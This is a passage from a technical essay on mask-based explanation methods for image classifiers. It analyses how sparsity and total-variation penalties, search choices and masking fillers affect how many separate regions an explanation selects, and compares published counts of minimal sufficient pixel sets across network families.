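Changing the label can require masking less of the image than making the score collapse. In one of their photographs, masking the complete explanation changed the label from colobus monkey to guenon, another kind of monkey. They conclude that ResNet-50 relied on the muzzle to distinguish the two. A necessary explanation may therefore include only the region that separates two similar classes and omit the evidence they share.

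The hitting-set rule can fail when the masking value is fixed. Kelly and Chockler show an example in which ResNet-50 labels both a photograph and a small part of it "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the photograph to that part (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. For a classifier that behaves like this, a sufficient explanation and a necessary one need not share any pixels.

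The hitting-set rule does hold under a stricter kind of sufficiency, which requires the classifier to keep the label whichever other pixels of the photograph are visible alongside the selected ones. Kelly and Chockler prove that a set of pixels that meets this requirement overlaps with every necessary explanation, for any classifier. The rest of the rule also holds, because a set is sufficient in this sense exactly when no necessary explanation lies entirely outside it. This stricter set may have to be larger and include more regions, since it always contains an ordinary sufficient explanation. (One of their lemmas states the containment the other way round, but this cannot be right in general, because an ordinary sufficient explanation has no smaller sufficient part.) Testing every combination of visible pixels is infeasible, so their program approximates these explanations by adding pixels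 in order of responsibility.

Complete explanations do not fit neatly with either of the positions that allow several regions. If revealing more never loses the label, any two complete explanations of an image overlap, so they cannot be the separate alternatives that Carter and colleagues look for. A complete explanation also does not have to cover all the relevant evidence. In the four-patch example, {A, B} is complete because it is both sufficient and necessary, although C and D each belong to a minimal sufficient set.

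Researchers also disagree about whether redundant regions should count as one explanation or several. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) discuss an election in which three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. If all three vote for the candidate, all three votes would have to change to reverse the result. Chockler and Halpern still accept each vote on its own as an explanation of the victory. Mothilal and colleagues' 2021 definition requires part of the explanation to be a full cause of the result in every situation considered, including the one with three votes, so it accepts only all three votes together.

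Chockler and Halpern apply the same argument to a photograph of a cat. A tool might find that any of three pairs of features is enough for the label: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Chockler and Halpern would accept these as three explanations, whereas Mothilal and colleagues' definition combines them into one. I find Chockler and Halpern's reading more natural as an answer to why the photograph was labelled "cat", but the combined explanation is more useful to someone who wants to know what would have to disappear for the label to change.

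### How averaging shares the credit

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods by how they remove features, which model output they examine and how they summarise the results. In this scheme, the 2017 masks and the extremal masks both summarise the results by selecting a subset of the image. Averaging methods instead give every part of the image a number, so they do not choose a set of regions.

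Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by many random masks $M$ and define the importance of a pixel $u$ as the average score over the masks that keep it:

$$I(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\;\big|\;M(u)=1\big].$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where, as *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023) explains, it divides what a group earns among its members. Applied to an image, it reveals the regions one at a time and credits each with the change in score when it appears, averaged over all possible orders. For $n$ regions, with $f(S)$ the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, region $i$ receives

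$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

If dog A appears first, it raises the score from 0.02 to 0.90. If it appears after dog B, it raises the score only from 0.88 to 0.95. The average of these two increases, 0.88 and 0.07, is 0.475. The table gives the results for all the regions, with, for comparison, a patch of grass that never affects the score. For RISE, each region is a single cell that a mask keeps with a probability of one half.

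| Region | RISE | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 0.925 | 0.475 |
| Dog B | 0.915 | 0.455 |
| Grass near the two dogs | 0.688 | 0 |
| Head of the split dog | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Hindquarters of the split dog | 0.490 | 0.430 |
| Grass near the split dog | 0.275 | 0 |

Both methods mark two regions of nearly equal importance in each image, so the result doesn't depend on which dog a search finds first. But the maps barely distinguish redundant from joint evidence. The Shapley values are almost the same in the two cases. The RISE values are also close after subtracting the value of the grass, at about 0.23 for each dog and 0.22 for each part of the split dog. The responsibility score of Chockler and colleagues does distinguish the cases, giving redundant dogs one half each and joint parts 1 each.

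Each region also gets less credit when many are redundant. Suppose ten dogs are on the lawn and the score is 1 if any of them is visible and 0 otherwise. Each dog has a Shapley value of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 would remove all ten from the map, even though any one of them is enough for the label. With RISE, a random mask almost always leaves some dog visible. The grass therefore has a value of 0.999 and each dog has a value of 1, so the dogs would be nearly impossible to make out.

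RISE's results also depend on how much of the image the random masks keep. If the masks keep each region with probability 0.1, showing dog A raises the average score by 0.80, while showing the head of the split dog raises it by 0.15. If they keep each region with probability 0.9, the figures are 0.15 for dog A and 0.75 for the head. Masks that hide most of the image thus favour regions that are enough for the classification by themselves, as the preservation game does, while masks that hide little favour regions whose loss destroys the classification.

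## What L1 sparsity and total variation do to the number of regions

The two-dog calculation used a flat penalty of 0.1 per region. Published objectives instead penalize area through L1 and usually boundaries through total variation (TV), and these two terms together determine how much a second region adds to the penalty. At the weights Fong and Vedaldi published in 2017, that increase is too small to explain why a mask would leave out a dog that matters.

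### Area and boundary length

For a mask of zeros and ones, the L1 norm is the number of selected cells, wherever they are. A mask with thirty-six selected cells has the same L1 norm whether the cells form one square, form two squares or are scattered singly over the image.

TV counts the boundary. Suppose a region has a boundary of length $L$, and we replace it with $k$ smaller copies of the same shape that have the same total area. Each copy is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times as wide, so the total boundary is

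$$k\cdot\frac{L}{\sqrt{k}}=\sqrt{k}\,L.$$

The TV penalty is therefore 41 per cent higher for two regions than for one, and twice as high for four. This discourages extra regions but still allows them.

Total variation (TV) penalizes scattered specks much more than a few compact regions. A square of 6 by 6 cells has a boundary of 24 cell edges. Two squares with half the area each have about 34 in total, and 36 isolated cells have 144. This is consistent with *EXP-CAM*, where an area penalty alone often produced "sparse, non-contiguous speckles" and adding TV suppressed them. The same method still gave each otter in a group its own explanation, so a penalty can remove specks without leaving only one region.

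TV also needs an area penalty beside it, because a mask that selects the whole image has no boundary and therefore zero TV. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. Removing the sparsity loss turned the masks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, almost uniformly white, while removing the smoothness loss only let fine noise back in. L1 therefore affects the number of regions even though it ignores their arrangement, because it penalises selecting the space between them.

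### The price of a second region in 2017

Fong and Vedaldi used a weight of 0.0001 for L1 and 0.01 for TV, on a mask of 28 by 28 cells. Suppose a dog fills 6 by 6 cells, which is about 5 per cent of the image, and that both penalties are sums over the coarse mask. Deleting a second dog of this size with a hard-edged square adds

$$36\times 0.0001+24\times 0.01=0.0036+0.24=0.2436$$

to the objective. Nearly all of this comes from the boundary.

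A second region may also merge with the first. Take two squares with sides of $s$ cells, facing each other across a gap of $g$ cells. Filling the gap removes the two facing sides and adds two new edges of length $g$, so the boundary changes by $2g-2s$ while the area grows by $sg$. With weights $\lambda_1$ for L1 and $\lambda_2$ for TV, filling is cheaper when

$$g<\frac{2\lambda_2 s}{2\lambda_2+\lambda_1 s}.$$

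For $s=6$ and the 2017 weights, the limit is about 5.8 cells, or 47 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. The class score will rarely prevent the gap from being filled, because in the deletion game filling it hides more of the image, which seldom raises the score.

TV therefore merges the regions over two dogs when the gap between them is narrower than about one dog's width. If the gap is 12 cells, filling it adds about 0.13 to the objective, so the two regions stay separate.

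### Why the published exponent matters

These penalties assume hard edges. Under that assumption, the 2017 objective would favor an absurd solution, blurring the entire photograph to remove a dog. Deleting all 784 cells adds 0.0784 in L1 and nothing in TV, which is less than a third of the penalty for a single dog-sized square.

Soft edges avoid this, because Fong and Vedaldi cube the differences between neighbouring cells. If the mask climbs from 0 to 1 in $w$ equal steps, each unit of boundary costs

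$$w\left(\frac{1}{w}\right)^3=\frac{1}{w^2},$$

so four steps cost a sixteenth as much as one jump. The saving for a whole region is smaller, because a soft edge covers extra cells and its outer steps run along a longer boundary. The table gives the price of a fully deleted core of 6 by 6 cells surrounded by square rings that fade out evenly.

| Steps from 1 to 0 | TV | L1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
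| 1 (hard edge) | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The price falls to about a tenth of the hard-edged one, and then stops falling because the growing area offsets the shorter jumps.

With the earlier invented scores for the two redundant dogs and edges of four steps, hiding both dogs gives an objective of 0.02 + 0.062 = 0.082. Hiding only dog A gives 0.88 + 0.031 = 0.911, and hiding the whole photograph gives at most 0.098. The mask with the lowest objective therefore has two regions.

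At these weights, the penalties suppress a second region only if hiding it lowers the remaining probability by less than about 0.03. This can happen when hiding the first region has already brought the probability close to zero, leaving the second little to contribute. The objective distinguishes poorly between hiding several regions and blurring the whole image, because hiding several regions scores only slightly better, and a third dog with edges of four steps would make blurring everything score better.

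The exponent also makes it less clear what counts as one region. If the mask drops by 0.2 between two neighbouring cells, the penalty is $0.2^3=0.008$, compared with 1 for a drop from 1 to 0. The mask can therefore dip slightly between two nearby regions with little penalty, and whether they count as one region or two depends on the threshold.

Later accounts sometimes omit the exponent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, restates the 2017 objective with a plain TV term. With an exponent of 1, a gradual edge gets no smaller a penalty than a sharp one, so implementing that formula with the 2017 weights would bring back the absurd solution. Phang and colleagues use an intermediate exponent by squaring the differences, which gives a ramp of $w$ steps a penalty of $1/w$ per unit of boundary.

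### Coarse cells, blurring and the starting disc

Other parts of the 2017 method also favour fewer regions, though they are not penalties. Each cell of the coarse mask covers 8 by 8 pixels, and Fong and Vedaldi blur the enlarged mask with a Gaussian of width 5. If that width is in pixels, an isolated, fully selected cell reaches only about 0.3 of its full strength, while the middle of a 6 by 6 block of cells is unaffected. Blurring also fills narrow gaps. An unselected strip one cell wide between two large selected blocks ends up at about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on how one enlarges the mask. A threshold of 0.3 would then merge the two blocks into one region even though the optimiser had separated them.

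The search starts from one region, a disc in the middle of the image. To split it in two, the optimiser has to restore the part in between, so the gap calculation applies in reverse. With hard edges, cutting a slot through a bar 6 cells high raises the total penalty until the slot is about 5.8 cells wide. A search that widens the slot one column at a time and accepts only improvements would therefore never open it.

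Gradient descent is easier with the exponent of 3, because lowering a wide area slightly adds almost nothing to the TV term. But there is little gradient in that direction. Restoring a cell reduces the L1 term by 0.0001, and it may also raise the class score if the cell contains any evidence. The final mask can therefore retain traces of the disc even when a mask with two regions has a lower objective. Fong and colleagues start with a mask that keeps the whole image, so it doesn't favour the centre.

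A simple experiment could separate the effect of the starting mask from that of the penalties: run the 2017 method twice on a photograph of two dogs, once from the central disc and once from a disc on each dog, and compare the final objectives. If the second run ends with two regions and a lower objective, the first run's search missed a better mask. If the two discs merge or one disappears, the penalties are more likely to be the cause of the single region.

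### Very small objects

Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that their masks failed to highlight very small objects, and they attribute this to the L1 and TV penalties. They noticed the failure by eye while testing on COCO and do not report a run without either penalty.

The explanation is plausible, but a small region has a short boundary, so its total penalty is lower than a large region's. The penalty for a small object is high only relative to how much masking the object can lower the class probability. If the probability of "dog" is 0.03 because the dog is tiny and a car dominates the scene, no mask can lower that probability by more than 0.03.

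The settings for this test also increased the penalty for each region. Fong and Vedaldi raised the L1 weight to 0.001 and lowered the exponent to 2. If the TV weight stayed at 0.01, the penalty for a core of 2 by 2 cells was about 0.07 even with the best choice of soft edges, compared with about 0.014 at the default settings. If the class of an object that size had a probability below 0.07, the penalty for masking the object would exceed any possible drop in that probability.

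Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) observed the same difficulty in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*. They found that some labelled objects in COCO and PASCAL, another collection of annotated scenes, had very small output scores, which greatly affected the optimisation of both their own masks and the 2017 masks. Object size and class probability probably both matter, and Fong and Vedaldi's remark does not separate the two effects.

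Small pieces of evidence do not always disappear from the mask, however. *iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2021) optimised masks with a smoothness term for a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some masks highlighted a single printed letter, "R". In one case, the classifier predicted COVID-19 with 43 per cent confidence when only the 6 per cent of pixels that the mask ranked highest were revealed.

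In a photograph with several dogs, the mask therefore risks leaving out the smaller dog mainly when that dog contributes little to the score. If the probability is still 0.6 after the large dog is hidden, hiding the small one is well worth the added penalty.

### Did smoothness cause the single region?

Fong and colleagues compared pictures of the first 60 images in the ImageNet validation set and attributed the single connected component in the older masks to smoothness. They did not say how many of these images contain more than one instance of an object, and only those images can show whether a mask misses an instance.

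The comparison also changes much more than the network and the game. If each method ran in its usual form, they differed in the following ways.

| | 2017 masks | 2019 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GoogLeNet | VGG16 |
| Game | Deletion | Preservation |
| Score | Class probability | Raw class score |
| Starting mask | Central disc | Whole image kept |
| Control of area | L1 penalty | Fixed areas, tried in turn |
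| Control of smoothness | TV penalty, coarse mask and blur | Masks built from smooth bumps |
| Search | 300 steps | 1,600 steps |

Any of these could change the number of regions. For example, including a second dog still raises the raw score after the probability has levelled off, and an area of 20 or 40 per cent leaves more room for separate regions than a small one.

The caption to the pictures also contains evidence against its own explanation. It says that the older masks highlight only one connected component, but that some have an "unnatural speckled nature", which means they have many components. In the accompanying text, Fong and colleagues call the older method unstable and suggest that the trade-off between L1 and TV is partly responsible. If TV was too weak to remove specks from some masks, it probably did not force all the others into a single region.

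The newer method's area constraint also favours short boundaries. With the default settings in Facebook's code, a rough calculation suggests that splitting a disc covering 10 per cent of the mask into two equal discs initially adds a little under 1 to the loss. The raw class scores in the two-dog examples were between 7 and 15, so this modestly favours one region. The code also multiplies the weight of the area constraint by 1.0035 at each of its 800 steps, making the weight about 16 times as large by the end.

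The extremal masks that picked out several animals therefore did so despite some pressure towards compactness. Smoothness may still have contributed to the difference between the two methods, especially for animals close together. For animals far apart, the starting disc and the choice of game are at least as likely to be responsible, because the 2017 method penalised soft-edged regions so lightly.

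### Removing the smoothness term

A cleaner test removes the term and keeps the rest of the method fixed. Qi and colleagues did this with I-GOS, which keeps the 2017 deletion objective but changes the search. I-GOS follows the average of the gradients along a path towards the fully blurred image, rather than the gradient at the current mask. This should help it avoid local optima. The search starts from a mask that keeps the whole image.

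Khorram and colleagues extended the method to iGOS++, which optimises one mask for deletion and another for preservation and requires their product to do well at both. They ran a similar ablation, and the table shows the results with and without a smoothness term. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores for insertion.

| Method and network | Mask size | Deletion, with | Deletion, without | Insertion, with | Insertion, without |
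|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS, VGG19 | 224 × 224 | 0.0336 | 0.0308 | 0.5246 | 0.3712 |
| I-GOS, VGG19 | 28 × 28 | 0.0899 | 0.0841 | 0.5701 | 0.5181 |
| iGOS++, ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 0.0328 | 0.0245 | 0.7261 | 0.6742 |
| iGOS++, ResNet-50 | 28 × 28 | 0.0929 | 0.0813 | 0.7284 | 0.6825 |

Removing the term slightly improved the deletion score and worsened the insertion score every time. Without it, a mask can lower the class score more efficiently while containing less of what the network needs to recognise the object. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign of artefacts, and the pattern across mask sizes supports that interpretation. For I-GOS, the insertion score fell by 29 per cent with the fine mask but by only 9 per cent with the coarse one, which has less room for artefacts.

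For iGOS++, the drop was 6 to 7 per cent at both sizes. The preservation half of its objective probably has some of the same effect, because a pattern that only fools the network is unlikely to be enough for the network to recognise the object. The methods were applied to different networks, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

These figures don't measure how many regions the masks had. A mask's insertion score could fall because the mask broke one dog into specks or because it left out the second dog, and the tables would look the same.

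Khorram and colleagues show an image of a tiger beetle for which the fine I-GOS mask is "highly scattered", so the TV term in the objective did not produce a single region here either. The mask covers a few points that break up the beetle's thin legs, which is enough to stop the network from recognising the beetle. The iGOS++ mask covers the legs in full, and 6 per cent of the pixels then give a confidence of 99.2 per cent.

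Qi and colleagues also varied the weights on the coarse mask, from 0.01 for L1 and 0.2 for TV up to 1 and 20. If the penalties were sums over the cells, these weights would make the penalty for any mask prohibitively large, so the code presumably averages them. A hard-edged region of 6 by 6 cells would then have a total penalty between about 0.007 and 0.66. When the weights increased a hundredfold, the deletion score of I-GOS rose only from 0.0825 to 0.0899, and the insertion score from 0.5418 to 0.5701.

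Counting regions would have been useful in this sweep, because the penalty for a second region changed so much. The sweep cannot separate the effect of L1 from that of TV, though, because the L1 and TV weights always rose together, in a ratio of 1 to 20. The distance at which two hard-edged squares merge depends only on that ratio, and for squares with sides of 6 cells it stayed at about 5.2 cells throughout.

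### Making boundaries cheaper at the edges of objects

Khorram and colleagues changed the smoothness term itself. Their bilateral total variation multiplies the cost of each change in the mask $M$ by a factor that depends on the image $I$:

$$\mathrm{BTV}=\sum_u e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla M(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta.$$

The factor is close to 1 where neighbouring pixels have similar colours, 0.37 where the colour changes by $\sigma$, and 0.02 where it changes by $2\sigma$. A mask boundary that follows the outline of a dog therefore adds little to the penalty, while one that cuts across its fur or the lawn incurs nearly the full penalty.

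Khorram and colleagues introduced the term to stop masks from scattering, but it should also make separate regions easier to keep. If the edges of both squares in the gap calculation fall on outlines with a factor of 0.37, merging the squares reduces the penalty by only 37 per cent of the former amount, while the new edges across the lawn are still penalised in full. At the 2017 weights, the largest gap worth filling shrinks from 5.8 cells to about 2.1. The term favours one complete region for one dog on a plain background and two for two dogs.

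Their ablation does not test this prediction, because it removes the bilateral term without ever replacing it with ordinary TV. It shows that having some smoothness term helps, but not whether the bilateral term helps more than ordinary TV would.

### Contiguous masks with little or no TV

Phang and colleagues tuned the total variation (TV) weight for networks that produce masks, and allowed it to be zero. When they trained such a network against a fixed classifier with only one of the two games, the best TV weights were 0.01 and 0.05, the highest values they tried. When the classifier kept learning from the masked images, the best weight was 0.001 in one case and zero in another.

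Yet Phang and colleagues report that masks trained against adapting classifiers were generally "more contiguous". In these experiments, the more contiguous masks had less smoothing. The likely reason is that scattered artefacts soon stop causing errors in a classifier that keeps learning, so the mask has to cover whole objects.

Phang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of TV, because they varied several settings at once in a random search and judged contiguity by eye. They also chose the best settings by how well the largest component located an object, so a second region could not improve a mask's result. But their findings suggest that fragmentation often comes from the classifier's weaknesses and that TV is only one remedy.

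*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses no TV term. Its loss combines a measure of how closely the masked image preserves the network's output, averaged over random alterations of the image, with a penalty on the mask's area. The resulting masks are nearly binary, with only a narrow transition between kept and removed pixels. The random alterations may make finely tuned patterns unreliable, as small shifts did in 2017. This would explain why an area penalty alone gives speckles in *EXP-CAM* but readable masks here, although the two methods differ in many other ways.

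### The missing experiment

*SSplain* (2025) comes closest to measuring what these terms do to the number of regions. It explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, and restricts its masks to blood-vessel pixels. In an ablation, it removes the sparsity constraint and the TV term and tracks a connected-components ratio as the highest-ranked pixels are added to the image. Using all the terms improved this ratio and the other measures.

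The result supports the view that the penalties affect connectedness, but applying it to images of separate objects, such as dogs on a lawn, would be risky. The sparsity constraint limits the number of selected pixels directly instead of using L1, and blood vessels already form a branching network. The ablation also does not compare the number of components with a known number of separate objects or pieces of evidence, so a better ratio could mean less noise or fewer relevant regions.

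A direct experiment would use one network, one game and one score on photographs with a known number of instances. It would then change one setting at a time:

- the TV weight, from zero upwards, with the area held fixed
- the L1 weight, with the TV weight held fixed
- the exponent, at 1, 2 and 3
- the size of the coarse cells and the amount of blurring
- the starting mask, including a central disc, the whole image and a disc on each instance

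For each mask, the experimenter would count the regions at several thresholds, ignoring specks below a stated size, and compare the count with the number of instances. They would also record the final value of the objective, which shows whether a mask with one region was the better solution or only the one the search happened to reach.

Besides counting the dogs, the experimenter would have to hide each one separately and both together, and record the scores, because the classifier may need only one dog or may rely on something else. A mask that omits a dog the classifier ignores is correct. If removing the omitted dog would lower the score substantially, the penalties or the search caused the omission.

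An even sharper test would be to paste two copies of the same dog onto a photograph of a lawn and gradually move them apart. Based on the geometry, with nearly hard edges and the 2017 ratio of weights, the regions should separate when the gap is slightly narrower than a dog. If they separate only at a much wider gap, or never, something other than L1 and TV is keeping them joined.

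## How many separate regions trained classifiers rely on

A second region in an explanation could come from the search or from the classifier, which may have two ways of recognising a dog. To find out which, one can change either the classifier or the search and keep the other fixed. In published measurements, the results change in both cases. These measurements give the number or size of minimal sufficient sets, not the number of connected regions the sets form, so they are only indirect evidence about the number of regions.

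### How much of the image is enough

Kelly and Chockler compared ResNet-50, MobileNet (a small convolutional network) and Swin-T (a small transformer) on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and two other collections. On average, 4 per cent of the image was enough to produce the original label, while a complete explanation, which also matches the model's confidence on the whole image, took 53 per cent. MobileNet needed more pixels than the other two models to produce the label, but the fewest extra pixels to match the original confidence.

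The size of the sufficient sets also depended on the ranking used to add pixels to the explanation. With a ranking from LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the image, the sets averaged 14 per cent of the image instead of 4. With Grad-CAM's ranking, they took about 5 per cent on ResNet-50 but 61 per cent on Swin-T. Swin-T needed few pixels with the original ranking, so the 61 per cent reflects how badly Grad-CAM ranks pixels for that model.

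### Alternatives, and parts that add up

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, counted minimal sufficient sets for 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the 7 by 7 grid of patches and the 90 per cent threshold from Shitole and colleagues, blurred the hidden patches, and ran a beam search that kept five combinations at a time. They then removed patches from each set one by one and counted the smaller sets, or sub-explanations, that kept at least half of the original confidence. These are the averages per image for seven of the networks.

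| Network | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Jiang, Khorram and Li call a network "disjunctive" if any one of several small sets of patches is enough for it, meaning the evidence is redundant. They call it "compositional" if it builds its confidence from many parts, so that losing one lowers the confidence only a little. This is a mild form of joint evidence, because the network still needs every patch in the set to reach 90 per cent.

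They conclude that transformers are more compositional and traditional convolutional networks more disjunctive. The table only partly supports this. The two older convolutional networks have the fewest sufficient sets of all 13 networks, but newer training raises ResNet-50 from 6.76 sets to 11.01. Training the transformer DeiT-S to imitate a convolutional network, which is called distillation, makes its results much more like those of the newer ResNet-50. How a network is trained seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a transformer.

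The number of sub-explanations also depends on the size of the sets. A set of eight patches contains 254 smaller non-empty sets, while a set of six contains 62. Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of ConvNeXt-T that differed only in normalisation, the step that rescales the signals inside a network. Set size does not distort this comparison, because both versions had 9.31 sufficient sets per image, with about 6.5 patches per set. The version with layer normalisation, which rescales all channels together, had 3,090 sub-explanations, and the version with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, had 673. Since the search was the same, this difference must come from the networks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction, so losing a patch that one of them depends on does more damage.

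Over three training runs, Swin-T averaged 8.51 sets (standard deviation 0.24) and a newer ResNet-50 averaged 9.10 (standard deviation 0.33), a small difference given the variation between runs. The difference in set size was much clearer, at 8.20 patches for Swin-T and 5.99 for the ResNet-50.

In many images, most networks have only a few sufficient sets, of similar sizes, and the differences between the networks' averages come largely from a minority of images. On photographs of a school bus and a water tower, for example, the distilled DeiT-S had 50 sufficient sets, while the other networks had between 3 and 19.

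Seven sets per image for VGG19 may seem hard to square with Shitole and colleagues, who found only one for most images on a VGG network. The likely explanation is overlap, because many of the seven probably share patches. The share of images for which Shitole and colleagues found several sets also varied with the search:

| Search | No shared patches | One shared patch allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial search | 11% | 13% |
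| Beam search, width 3 | 13% | 26% |
| Beam search, width 15 | 18% | 31% |

The network did not change between the rows, so the wider searches found alternatives that the narrower ones had missed. A count from a limited search is best read as a minimum.

A set of patches can have at most as many separate regions as it has patches, though these results don't give the actual number of regions. Jiang and colleagues found that two patches, and so at most two regions, were enough for up to 20 per cent of images on the newer convolutional networks and distilled transformers, and for about 10 per cent on the other transformers.

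The kind of image also matters. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, used ReX on a classifier for brain tumours and another for skin lesions, and found that multiple explanations "do not occur in our datasets". This makes sense if most of the images show a single abnormality, and it gives some support for using a single contour in medical imaging, but they mention it only in passing and give no count.

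Ordinary photographs seem to offer more alternatives. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) looked for the smallest single patch from which a network could classify each of 5,000 images. Other patches of the same size were often recognisable too, though with lower scores. Testing patches individually, without combining them, can therefore also reveal redundant evidence.

### Where different networks find their evidence

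*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* compares the size and location of sufficient sets for 15 networks from five families, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The sets found by ReX only had to preserve the original label, at any confidence. They averaged 5 to 8 per cent of the image for ConvNeXt, 5 to 7 per cent for EVA (a family of large transformers) and 10 to 16 per cent for ordinary vision transformers. The averages were 13 to 14 per cent for ResNet-152 and 23 to 25 per cent for the older Inception networks.

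The sets also lay in different places. Between the best networks of each family, the average Dice coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in size explain some of this low overlap. If EVA Giant's set covers 5.2 per cent of an image and lies entirely inside an Inception set that covers 22.4 per cent, the coefficient is only 0.38. But EVA Giant and ConvNeXt have sets of similar size, and their average coefficient was only 0.29.

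This does not show that the networks rely on different evidence, because the comparison used only the highest-ranked set for each network. Suppose two networks can each classify the image from either dog on the lawn alone. If one ranks the left dog first and the other ranks the right dog first, their overlap is zero, even though either dog is enough for both networks.

Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly by showing one network the pixels that another network's saliency map ranked highest. They measured the first network's average confidence as more of the image appeared, on a scale where 0 is its confidence in a fully blurred image and 1 is its confidence in the original. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with VGG19's ranking and 0.95 with its own, while VGG19 scored 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's ranking. The parts that VGG19 uses are thus mostly good evidence for ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T can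 also use parts that are weaker evidence for VGG19. Networks probably share more evidence than the low overlap of their top-ranked sets suggests.

### Scattered pixels that are enough

Each patch in Jiang and colleagues' grid is large enough to show a recognisable piece of an object. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead searched over individual pixels. They studied three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and used the procedure that hides the least important features one by one.

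They kept the last 5 per cent of the pixels, about 51 per image, and set the rest to zero. ResNet20 classified these images with 92.48 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.52 per cent for the full images. The other two networks lost less than half a percentage point. When 5 per cent of the pixels were kept at random instead, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Four people shown the last 5 per cent of the pixels got 19.2 per cent right.

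Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where people see nothing meaningful. An explanation made of 51 scattered pixels might have dozens of connected regions. It would be faithful, since the network does give the label when it sees only those pixels, but a reader could learn little from it or from its number of regions. Smoothing the explanation into one or two regions would make it easier to read but hide the overinterpretation.

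The pixels were also specific to the network that selected them. One ResNet18 classified images reduced to its own selected pixels with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, classified the same images with 25.8 per cent accuracy. The saliency maps that transferred fairly well between networks in Jiang and colleagues' test were coarser, with 28 by 28 cells that each covered many pixels of the photograph. Broad regions therefore seem to contain evidence that many networks can use, while a particular set of scattered pixels may be useful to only one.

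Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels nevertheless contain real statistical patterns. New networks they trained only on the remnants classified other remnants almost as well as ordinary networks classify full images. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the first network chose the pixels that best supported its own prediction. The pattern of gaps could therefore reveal the label, and the new networks may have learned partly from that.

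On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that follows gradients and hides many pixels at once. Inception v3 needed on average 9 per cent of the image to reach a confidence of at least 90 per cent. In an image of a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table, and across 1,000 photographs they were concentrated along the borders. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But on CIFAR-10, the faster search also tended to keep pixels near the edges, more so than the original search. Both searches found sufficient sets, so where the pixels lie depends partly on which search is used. Pixels nearer the centre might therefore also be enough for Inception v3.

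### What replaces the hidden pixels

The most serious objection to all the counts is that most of these experiments test a classifier on images that look nothing like its training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls the resulting distortion missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that it can arise when the masking pattern itself becomes associated with certain predictions. A small sufficient set may then mean that the network needs little evidence, or only that it copes well with masking. Similarly, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* suggests that Inception's large sets may show that it handles masked images badly.

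Jiang and colleagues repeated their count for four networks with a uniform grey in place of blur. LeViT-256 is another distilled transformer.

| Network | Sets, blur | Sets, grey | Patches, blur | Patches, grey | Sub-explanations, blur | Sub-explanations, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.76 | 6.62 | 7.28 | 7.65 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 9.38 | 6.14 | 6.98 | 5,360 | 769 |
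| Swin-T | 8.90 | 10.03 | 8.01 | 6.99 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | 12.59 | 11.01 | 5.50 | 6.33 | 254 | 235 |

With blur, Swin-T needs more patches than any of the other models. With grey, it needs fewer than ResNet-50 and has more alternatives than ConvNeXt-T. The claim that transformers need larger sets therefore depends on the filler, at least for Swin-T. Jiang and colleagues suggest that grey may also suppress evidence for rival classes, so fewer patches are enough for a confident prediction. With either filler, LeViT-256 has the most sufficient sets and ResNet-50 the fewest, and ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T have the most sub-explanations. However, Swin-T's lead over ResNet-50 in sub-explanations shrinks from about 24 times to 6.

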